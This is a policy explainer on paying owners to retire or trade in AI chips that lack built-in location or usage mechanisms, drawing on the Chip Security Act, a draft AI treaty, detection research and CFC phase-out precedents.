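# Buyback and trade-in incentives for retiring ungoverned AI accelerators

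## Ungoverned AI chips and what a buyback or trade-in would do

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train AI models and run them (inference). The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do the same work. Some researchers and legislators want future accelerators to carry a mechanism that verifies or limits where or how each chip runs. The chips already sold will lack it, and many will keep working for years. Owners could be offered money to surrender these chips, in a buyback, or credit towards a chip that has the mechanism, in a trade-in. Governments and utilities have run both kinds of scheme for guns, cars and refrigerators. No government or chipmaker appears to have run one for AI chips, so most of the evidence has to come from those other fields.

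A chip is governed if it has a working, tamper-resistant mechanism for verifying or limiting where or how it is used, and ungoverned if it has none. The installed base is all working chips on a given date, wherever they are. Chips differ greatly in speed, so it helps to count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100.

### Why computing capacity is a point of control

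Training a leading AI model takes data, algorithms and computing capacity, or "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world, but chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to sell. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for hardware mechanisms on this difference. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and the Dutch firm ASML makes key machines for the factories. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect few other chips.

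Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings and a lot of electricity. Ansari also notes that the number of arithmetic operations in a run gives a rough measure of what the resulting model can do, so legislatures can set a legal threshold, as the European Union did at 10²⁵ operations.

Ansari names several weaknesses of this lever. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, and new training methods can spread a run over many sites. As a result, a fixed stock of ungoverned chips could do more in three years than it can now, even though each chip will look slow by then.

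### What a governed chip could do, and how much of it exists

Location verification is the furthest along. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometres away (5 milliseconds each way at 300,000 kilometres a second). The actual limit is shorter because signals travel more slowly in cable. An owner can make the chip look more distant by delaying the reply. To make it look closer, the owner would need another machine near the landmark to answer in its place. As a guard against this, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it.

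*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that software-only location verification would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a brief in favour of location checks, acknowledges that software and firmware are easier to spoof than tamper-proof hardware, which would need significant further research, but argues that a smuggler equipping a large data centre would have to spoof many thousands of chips. Timing checks also reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

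A commercial product already does part of this job. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing capacity) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The customer installs Fleet Intelligence on the server, and the program sends readings to Nvidia. It works with the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chip, but only the last two get cryptographic attestation, a signed proof that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact,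 according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

An H100 running this tool probably still counts as ungoverned, since the owner controls the server the tool runs on. A Blackwell chip with attestation is harder to classify. The designers of a buyback would have to decide which chips count as ungoverned, and their decision would greatly change the number of eligible chips.

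Usage reporting built into the chip is less mature. But cloud companies already keep billing records of which accelerators a customer rents and for how long, which Ansari rates as deployable now. Researchers have also trained classifiers that identify AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. No one has systematically tested those classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. They also depend on the data centre's cooperation, and a built-in mechanism would matter most when the owner doesn't cooperate.

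On-chip metering would count a chip's operations in hardware. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. A stronger design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still requiring research and development, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another 4 years before enough governed chips are in use.

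Expiring licences would go further. Under what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a chip would run only while it held a valid cryptographic licence. In one design that Ansari describes, about 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip would each hold a usage allowance that runs down with every authorised computation. Together the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. These are still proposals, and Nvidia, the largest seller, opposes them. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers would exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

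### Why a rule for new chips leaves the installed base alone

No one can add new circuitry to a finished chip. A retrofit, meaning a mechanism added after sale through firmware or attached hardware, may be possible for some models. But a rule for new chips does not by itself lead to retrofits, so old chips can keep running without the mechanism.

Suppose the world has 100 units of ungoverned capacity when a rule takes effect, every new chip after that is governed, and total capacity doubles each year. After three years the total is 800 units and the ungoverned share has fallen to one eighth, but the ungoverned quantity is still 100 units, minus any chips that have failed or been scrapped. Much of the disagreement over paying owners is about whether the share or the quantity matters more. If danger depends on the share, growth removes most of the danger without any payment. If it depends on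 whether someone can assemble enough ungoverned chips for a particular purpose, growth doesn't help, and only retiring chips does.

The number of ungoverned chips would also change from 100 units before the rule began. Ansari cites an estimate that widespread governed chips with on-chip metering are five and a half to eight years away, and manufacturers would go on selling ungoverned ones for most of that time. A rule could also make old chips more attractive to buyers who want to avoid oversight. That demand would expand the grey market, which is resale outside authorised channels, including smuggling past export controls.

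### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the US bill closest to requiring any such mechanism. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Unnamed people told Eastland that the Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed in early December to put it in the final defence package, and that the bill had changed little (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet released or passed the final package at that point, but the Act was likely to become law.

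In June 2026, Huizenga (2026) offered a full text of the bill as an addition to the House defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The text gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The definition is broad enough to include timed location checks, periodic on-site audits, or a reliable company's attestation that all its chips are accounted for. It also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. A new chip could therefore comply with the Act and still be ungoverned in the sense used here.

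The June text mostly does not cover chips already sold. It applies no requirement to chips in the United States. A chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner also seems to be exempt, because the requirement applies when a chip is shipped or transferred. An old chip would therefore be covered if its owner sends it abroad or if it changes hands in a foreign country. The Secretary may still verify the location and ownership of chips exported earlier and keep a register of them. The final text could change any of this.

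The Chip Security Act has no buyback or trade-in clause. Its closest provision directs the Secretary to develop incentives for the industry to build security mechanisms into chips, but does not cover retiring old ones. Its cost is also on a different scale from that of a buyback. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost $12 million over 2026–2031, for ten additional staff.

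The government might not require stronger mechanisms until about four years after enactment, according to Rehman's reading of the committee text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, counts two years for an assessment and up to two more to act on it. The June text has the same deadlines.

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans to propose a separate bill next year that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to check it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Chips sold before such a law would presumably have no way to check a licence, so Congress would have to exempt them, order a retrofit where one is possible, or ban them, with or without compensation.

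### How a scheme would run

No buyback or trade-in scheme for ungoverned AI chips is in operation, so the steps described here are drawn from schemes for other goods. An illustrative case is a university that bought 512 H100s in 2023, in 64 servers of eight chips each.

The sponsor, whether a government or a chipmaker, first decides who is eligible by listing the models that count and setting a date by which the owner must already have held them. Without the cutoff date, dealers could buy up cheap used chips to hand them in. Paying for smuggled chips rewards smuggling, but excluding them leaves out some of the hardware governments worry about most.

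The sponsor then offers to pay owners per chip or per H100-equivalent until a deadline. It can post one price for everyone or invite owners to name their own prices and accept the lowest bids.

If the university accepts, it wipes its data, removes the 64 servers and ships them. The sponsor then checks the serial numbers against the manufacturer's records and powers up the chips, because paying for dead boards removes no capacity.

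Destroying the chips ensures they can never be used again. Storing them leaves open a retrofit or some later permitted use, but somebody has to guard them for as long as they are worth stealing, and a future government could start running them again.

A trade-in adds one more step, replacing the old chips. The sponsor has to choose whether to match them by number or by capacity. If the new model is several times faster, a chip-for-chip exchange leaves the university with far more compute than before, all of it governed. If the old servers have to leave months before the new ones arrive, research stops in between, and the university will want more in return.

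A buyback gives the owner cash, which they can spend on anything, including other ungoverned chips. A trade-in ties the payment to a governed replacement, so it has little appeal for an owner who wants to leave the business. It also cannot begin until governed chips are available. Chips with location checks may be available soon or already, depending on what counts as a location check, but chips with expiring licences are years off.

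Buybacks and trade-ins can be voluntary or can accompany a ban, and people use "buyback" for either, which causes confusion. Under a voluntary offer, the owner can lawfully keep the chip, so the offer has to be worth more to the owner than the chip. Under a ban, possession becomes illegal after a certain date and the payment is compensation. An owner who refuses it must then hide the chip, send it abroad or break the law openly, so a lower price may be enough.

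### Four terms, and the questions that divide the positions

A reservation price is the lowest payment an owner will accept to give up an item. Someone whose old bicycle has sat in the shed for years might take $20 for it, while a neighbour who rides the same model to work every day would refuse $200.

An additional retirement is one that would not have happened without the payment. If a shop gives a $50 voucher for a washing machine that the customer was going to take to the dump anyway, the retirement is not additional.

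Adverse selection is the tendency of an offer to attract the items that matter least to its purpose. If a school pays pupils to hand in their phones to make lessons quieter, they will hand in broken phones they no longer use.

Refill means acquiring new items that offset those given up. For example, a smoker who sells a pack of cigarettes to a worried sister and then buys another has refilled. For chips, only new ungoverned capacity counts as refill.

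These effects compound. If owners hand in 1,000 H100-equivalents, but would have scrapped 600 of them that year anyway and spend part of the money on 100 ungoverned units from the grey market, the sponsor has paid for 1,000 units and removed 300. Each unit removed then costs more than three times the posted price. If those 300 came from university laboratories that nobody was worried about, the buyback might reduce risk by almost nothing.

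The choice between paying now, waiting or retrofitting, and imposing a legal duty first depends largely on who accepts the offer, which chips they hand in, and how much each unit of risk removed costs. Under a voluntary offer, reservation prices determine who accepts, and the owners who most want to escape oversight may well have the highest. The chips they hand in could be in heavy use or about to be scrapped. H100-equivalents are only a proxy for risk, since they measure capacity and ignore who holds it, but they allow a comparison with other uses of the same money, such as the software location check that IAPS priced at under $1 million.

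## The case for paying owners to give up old chips

Nobody seems to have published a full plan for buying back ungoverned chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, in a short passage on how governments could bring existing chips under monitoring. The passage is in an appendix to a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

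The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues believe superintelligence built before then could cause human extinction, so they want every data centre capable of training it to be monitored. They also argue that the number of unmonitored chips matters, not only their share of the total.

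### What the draft treaty would pay for

Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors can only check chips they know about, so any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government has declared. Smaller holdings could stay where they are.

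Payment is one of about a dozen methods for finding and gathering these clusters. Governments could buy chips and place them in monitored facilities. Owners could also keep their chips but house them in such a facility, perhaps encouraged by subsidised electricity. Governments would buy broken chips at a reduced price so that officials could certify their destruction and nobody could repair them and run them unmonitored. The passage gives no prices or budget.

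Only the broken chips would be destroyed. Working chips would keep running permitted jobs, such as inference on existing models, and owners who kept theirs would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The university in the earlier example could keep the computing capacity of its 512 H100s and lose only physical control of them. That should reduce the lowest payment it would accept, though Scher and colleagues don't make this point. The chips would still be ungoverned, since they would be controlled by inspectors, cameras and locked doors rather than a built-in mechanism.

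Scher and colleagues rate each method by the size of cluster it could help a government find within its own borders. The table shows their ratings for payment and how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the two limits.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Target for registering clusters | Rating of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Not marked as useful |
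| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Not marked as useful |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Very useful |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Very useful |

These ratings are only judgements, but they help clarify an ambiguous claim in the passage, that storage and compensation programmes "could account for a large fraction of the total domestic consolidation effort". This probably means a large fraction of the work, rather than of the chips. Scher and colleagues say that the vast majority of chips are in relatively few facilities, and those big sites would mostly stay in place with monitoring added. Payment would matter for the many small clusters, which take up a lot of officials' time but hold a small part of the world's capacity.

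The timetable also shows how hard small clusters are to locate and consolidate. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to do this for every cluster above the threshold, but the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

Under the draft treaty, owners of clusters above the threshold would have a legal duty to report them, and payment would make it easier to comply. Scher and colleagues also mention eminent domain, which lets the US government take private property for public purposes if it compensates the owner. A government using that power would be legally required to pay for the chips but would not need the owner's consent.

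### Why the line is at 16 chips

The times in the table are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that an H100 processes 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that speed, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 16 chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The 16 chips would take roughly 630,000 seconds, or a little over a week, to perform 10²² operations. Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, about two years.

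An owner with just under 16 H100s could exceed the lower limit unnoticed, but reaching the banned level would be impractical. The 16-chip threshold also spares hobbyists, since that many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower threshold would cover more clusters, but Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find. They accept that the threshold might still have to drop to 8.

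At the same speed, a slightly larger cluster, such as the university's 512 H100s, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. In under ten weeks it could perform as many operations as went into training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The university would also need data and skilled staff to build such a model, but clusters of this size have enough computing power that a treaty of this kind could not cover only the giant data centres.

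The line would also become less safe over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take one twenty-seventh as many, and 16 H100s could perform them in 27 days instead of two years. The draft treaty would restrict AI research partly to slow this trend.

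Owners could also pool their chips. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s add up to about 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days if the connections between sites caused no delay, though in practice they would cause some. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a run on 100,000 chips split among 20 sites and argues that a government bent on cheating could easily afford it even at 30% extra cost. The draft treaty forbids owners to network small clusters to get around the threshold, but officials can hardly enforce that against clusters they don't know about.

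### Where searches fail

The best argument for paying small owners comes from work on detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which part of an AI agreement would fail first as the computing capacity needed to break it shrinks, and concludes that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to become intractable. New chips come from a handful of factories that governments can watch. Inspectors can monitor chips in a declared facility or, as a last resort, cut the power. Hidden chips are harder to control because someone has to find them first.

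Small clusters are hard to spot from above, largely because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and uses cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers, so the site looks unusual from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

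Electricity records have the same problem. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents uses about 100 kilowatts, and millions of mid-size commercial customers use similar amounts. Data centres have an unusually steady load, but so do telephone exchanges and businesses with a lot of refrigeration.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on one open analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small number, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide, and they can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart similarly think that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster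 using about as much power as 5,500 American homes.

Sales records fill part of the gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even a traced chip may be hard to find, because tracing identifies the company that owns it but not the building it is in.

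Owners know where their chips are, and a payment gives them a reason to tell. The cost of a search depends on how many buildings inspectors have to rule out, which rises steeply as clusters get smaller. The cost of a buyback depends mainly on how many chips people bring in. Searching is therefore much cheaper than a buyback for a site with 100,000 chips, but a buyback may well be cheaper for 50 chips in the back room of an engineering firm.

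This cost comparison is a reconstruction that Koopmanschap and Barten do not make themselves. They say that whistleblower programmes "and other incentives to surface hidden data centers" could complement detection, but they do not specify payments to owners. Their categories for the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements also do not include compensation for owners.

### Paying small owners to move their chips

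Scher and Thiergart suggest a milder kind of payment. Governments could offer tax incentives or infrastructure support to owners of small quantities of chips, such as universities and startups, who move them into large data centres. Governments could also provide cheap shared computing so that these institutions would not need to own chips. Both measures are meant to reduce the number of operators that a later agreement would have to deal with.

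Scher and Thiergart include this measure among those that need to start early, because any later agreement will have to locate old chips that lack sophisticated built-in mechanisms. A government could begin at once, since the measure needs no treaty or new kind of chip. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that centralising computing capacity may not be politically feasible.

Most American universities pay little or no income tax, and a startup that isn't yet profitable may owe none, so a tax break would do little for these owners unless the government paid it out as cash. Free rack space and electricity would probably appeal to them more, since power and cooling are among the larger costs of running a cluster.

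Shared computing reduces the need to own chips but does not require anyone to surrender them. A laboratory with cheap access to a national cluster might retire its old servers, or it might keep them running and use both. To reduce the number of chips outside large data centres, the government would have to make access conditional on handing over old chips, which would make the offer close to a trade-in.

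Other work on monitoring AI chips recognises the problem of old chips but proposes solutions other than paying owners to give them up. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design for checking large training runs and noted that sellers had already shipped hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the design required. Governments might be unable to retrofit these chips or even locate them. The system could therefore reliably detect only training runs above a certain size, and anyone using the old chips could stay below it. Shavit expected the old chips to matter less as newer ones got faster, and proposed a directory recording who owns each chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss adding secure hardware to existing chips, or waiting for newer chips to displace them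 from frontier development.

Someone who favours payment could reply that a displaced chip still works. Its first owner may no longer want it for training leading models, but another buyer could use it for a training run that needs less compute because of better algorithms. Buying back the chip would lower the minimum Shavit describes, because fewer unmonitored chips would be left to assemble.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a trade-in of AI chips, so the case for one has to be based on schemes for cars and refrigerators. It depends on owners, such as working laboratories, who will replace the chips they give up.

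### Whether an offer would reach hidden chips

The detection argument supports payment only if the offer brings in chips that a search would have missed. But the offer may attract owners who would not have hidden their chips, such as a university that would have declared them anyway. A firm that has forgotten about two servers in a storeroom might respond to the money, which would be a gain because officials may not have known about them. Someone hiding a cluster for a banned training run has little reason to sell it.

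A buyback could look successful while barely reducing the number of deliberately hidden clusters. Suppose a country has 1,000 clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, and the government finds 900 of them through compulsory reporting and sales records. Of the 100 still missing, 80 belong to owners who overlooked the rule or put off complying, and 20 belong to people hiding them on purpose. The government then offers to buy the missing clusters and gets 60 of the 80 and 1 of the 20. The number of missing clusters falls from 100 to 39, but the number of deliberately hidden ones falls only from 20 to 19.

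The 60 other purchases still have some value because they raise the share of missing clusters that were deliberately hidden from one in five to about one in two. If investigators can track down ten of the missing clusters, they would expect to catch two deliberate hiders without the buyback and about five with it. This assumes that deliberate hiders are as easy to find as forgetful owners, which is surely too generous. Still, payment could help a search by removing distractions, even when the people it most needs to reach refuse the money, but only if someone is searching.

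Scher and colleagues write that a purely voluntary approach, in which owners choose to submit chips for monitoring, would be politically easier but probably could not provide the assurance a treaty needs. Some owners would refuse, and governments would distrust each other, with the United States and China each assuming the other was hiding chips. A list of surrendered chips cannot settle that suspicion because it leaves out the chips that owners kept.

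They accordingly rate storage and compensation programmes as only somewhat useful for checking on another country, for clusters of every size from 16 H100-equivalents up. A government running a secret project would not hand over its chips to its own programme. Buybacks also have trouble reaching chips abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and an American buyback would not reach most of these unless it paid people to smuggle them out.

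The case for payment is therefore narrower than the detection argument first suggests. Payment could get careless and reluctant owners to turn in their chips, provided that owners also have a duty to report and there is some effort to find those who don't. The closest evidence on who comes forward without such a duty is from gun buybacks.

One reason to pay owners who would never hide their chips is that they may sell them to someone who would. When the university replaces its 512 H100s, it may sell them to a broker, who may resell them to someone the university has never heard of. Buying the chips first prevents this. Scher and colleagues would buy broken chips for a similar reason, that somebody might repair them, but they don't extend this reasoning to working chips. Their treaty would make buying working chips less necessary, since a government would have to give 14 days' notice of any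 transfer and get it approved. Without such a treaty, an owner can usually sell old chips to another domestic buyer without telling anyone, so a buyback would have to offer more than that buyer does.

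## The case for waiting, or for updating the chips in place

A government could also leave old chips alone and let new ones outnumber them. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the case for this in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The paper is mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since nobody can recall the copies already in circulation, Gomes wants to build safeguards into the chips that run them. Old chips would lack these safeguards. He accepts that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity would stay outside the plan for years, and calls this "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one".

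Gomes argues that governance has to cover new computing capacity but doesn't have to cover everything. If every new accelerator carries a governance mechanism, the ungoverned fraction falls as those chips spread. Some smuggling would remain, and Gomes would limit it through export enforcement, ownership tracking and inspections. He cites two precedents, the Montreal Protocol's phase-out of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons and the phase-out of leaded petrol. In both cases, governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated a transition of several years. Gomes does not discuss buybacks, but if he is right, there is much less reason to pay for one.

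### Chlorofluorocarbons and leaded petrol

The two precedents had different results after sales stopped. A car burns a tank of petrol within weeks, so lead stopped coming out of exhausts soon after filling stations stopped selling leaded fuel. Governments did not have to retire the old cars, because most engines could run on unleaded fuel.

CFCs stay in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam for decades. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020) estimated the size of this stock, called the "bank", in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*. In their model, each year's emissions are a fraction of the bank that leaks out plus a fraction of new production that escapes almost at once. Ending production stops the emissions from new production, but the bank keeps leaking until it is empty. They found that the banks of the two main CFCs were probably larger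 than recent international assessments had suggested.

Lickley and colleagues then projected when chlorine over Antarctica would fall back to its 1980 level, a common benchmark for recovery of the ozone hole. If nobody destroys the banks, that happens in 2080. Destroying them all would have brought the date forward to 2074 if done in 2020, or to 2067 if done in 2000. Complete destruction is an idealised case, since nobody could recover all of the material. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and destroying the banks in 2000 would have prevented emissions equivalent to about 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. About 25 billion of those tonnes had leaked by 2020.

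This partly supports Gomes. Governments left the banks in place, but the ozone layer still began to recover, largely because other chemicals with short lifetimes in the atmosphere declined quickly. The banks delayed recovery by about 13 years. A similar delay might be tolerable for chips, depending on what people could do with the old ones in the meantime.

Like a refrigerator full of CFCs, and unlike a tank of petrol, a chip goes on working after sales end. Chips are in some ways a harder problem than CFCs, because running a chip does not use it up the way leaking gradually depletes CFCs. Better algorithms also let an old chip do more each year, while a kilogram of CFC does roughly the same damage whenever it escapes. On the other hand, most old chips will probably never be used for anything dangerous, whereas CFCs leak whether or not anyone wants them to.

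The CFC case also shows that the remaining stock is hard to measure. One method calculates the bank by subtracting estimated emissions from reported production, so the result is a small difference between two large totals. When Lickley and colleagues assumed that production of one CFC was 5% higher than reported, this method's estimate of the 2011 bank rose by about 50%. Counts of hidden chips have the same weakness. If the world had 5% more frontier AI chips than the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted, there would be about a million more to find, which would double the number that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

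### Why the share can fall while the danger rises

Suppose total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, every chip sold after a cut-off date is governed, and no old chip fails. Suppose also that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, so a given chip can do three times as much useful work. The table starts with 100 units of ungoverned capacity at the cut-off.

| Years after the cut-off | Total capacity | Old chips' share of capacity | Work the old chips can do (cut-off = 100) |
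|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 1 | 250 | 40% | 300 |
| 2 | 625 | 16% | 900 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 6.4% | 2,700 |

After three years the old chips are a small part of total capacity, but more efficient algorithms let each surviving chip do the work of 27 at the cut-off. If *G* is the yearly growth factor for total capacity, *A* the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and *s* the fraction of old chips that survive each year, then after *t* years the old chips' share is (*s*/*G*)^*t* and the work they can do has changed by a factor of (*sA*)^*t*. So when *sA* is greater than 1, the old chips can do more work each year even as growth in total capacity reduces their share.

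If 10% of the old chips fail each year, about 73% are left after three years, and their share is then 4.7%. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the surviving chips can together do about 20 times as much work as all the old chips could at the cut-off. Two-thirds of the remaining chips would have to disappear every year to keep that amount of work from rising.

Nobody knows either growth rate precisely. There is no complete count of AI chips, so 2.5 is an assumption within a range of perhaps two to four. The computing requirements of the largest training runs have doubled roughly every six months, according to Ansari, which puts their annual growth at about the top of that range. But these runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips if developers devote a larger share of their chips to each run or train for longer. After three years, the old chips' share is 12.5% at twofold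 annual growth and 1.6% at fourfold.

The threefold annual gain in efficiency is the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite for training. If the rate is only twofold, each old chip does the work of 8 after three years, and if it is fivefold, the work of 125. The rate affects how much the old chips matter, but anywhere in this range their share still falls and the work each can do still rises.

The gain may be much larger for running models than for training them. Gomes cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reports that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year over that period, which explains only about a twofold drop. The remaining 140-fold drop amounts to roughly 13-fold a year. Part of it probably reflects thinner profit margins. Gomes also cites Epoch AI figures showing that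 prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task, so 13-fold is a poor forecast for any particular use. But someone with old chips can download a newer, more efficient open-weight model without training anything, and Gomes writes about how easy this has become.

Better algorithms let old chips do more work, but that does not always make them more dangerous. Owners of governed chips benefit from the same algorithms, so a developer with only old chips would fall further behind the leading companies. If the worry is that someone will secretly build the world's most capable model, the old chips' falling share of total computing power is reassuring, and this is roughly why Shavit expected them to matter less over time. It is less reassuring if the worry is a fixed capability, such as a model good enough to help carry out a serious cyberattack. Old chips get closer to that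 capability each year, however fast the world's total computing power grows. Defences might improve too, but the calculation does not include them.

The same arithmetic also weakens the case for a buyback. If algorithms improve threefold a year and a buyback removes half the old chips, then within eight months the remaining half could do as much work as all of them could before. If it removes nine-tenths, catching up would take about 25 months. Paying for the chips might still be worthwhile if a government used that time to develop defences or find the remaining chips.

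### The decline starts only when governed chips ship

Gomes's argument applies only once new chips carry a mechanism, and for on-chip metering that could be 18 months to 4 years away even if development began now. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the stock of chips without metering would grow about fourfold in 18 months and 39-fold in four years. Three years after metering arrives, chips sold before then would be 6.4% of the total in either case, but there would be nearly ten times as many of them in the slower case.

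This suggests that an early buyback would achieve little. At this rate, if the world has 100 units of ungoverned capacity today, manufacturers will add another 150 over the next year. Even a buyback that removed all 100 would leave 150 at the end of the year, more than there is now. Gomes is right that new production has to come first. A simpler mechanism, such as a location check, could be ready sooner than metering and would start the decline in ungoverned capacity earlier, but only for chips that someone might move to the wrong place.

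The argument also depends on all new chips complying. If 10% of new capacity were ungoverned, for example because of smuggled components or a manufacturer in a country that refuses to join, ungoverned capacity would grow from the original 100 units to about 246 three years after the cut-off. That would be 16% of total capacity instead of 6.4%. Buying back every old chip would then remove less than half of the ungoverned capacity.

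Something similar seems to have happened with CFCs. Countries agreed to stop nearly all production by 2010, but emissions of one of them, CFC-11, rose after 2012. Lickley and colleagues could not explain the whole rise by leaks from old equipment, and unreported production fits the measurements better. They estimate that this production also added about 140,000 tonnes to the bank, the CFC-11 still held in equipment, which will go on leaking even if the production has stopped.

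### Which installed chips can take an update

If waiting leaves the old chips usable, a government could try to govern them in place. Location checks are the easiest mechanism to add. The chips already have the communication hardware and secret signing keys they need, so a firmware update could be enough, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that timed location checks have worked on H100s.

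Nvidia has built an optional software update that could indicate the country where a chip is running, and had demonstrated it privately by December 2025, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. The software estimates location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, and operators can also use it to monitor their chips' health and inventory. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell generation and was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

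Fleet Intelligence, the tool that Nvidia now requires some cloud companies to use, fits this description. Its list of supported chip generations does not include Ampere, the A100's generation. So for now, Blackwell and later chips can receive the strongest version of the update, Hopper chips can receive a weaker version without attestation, and Ampere chips may not be able to receive any.

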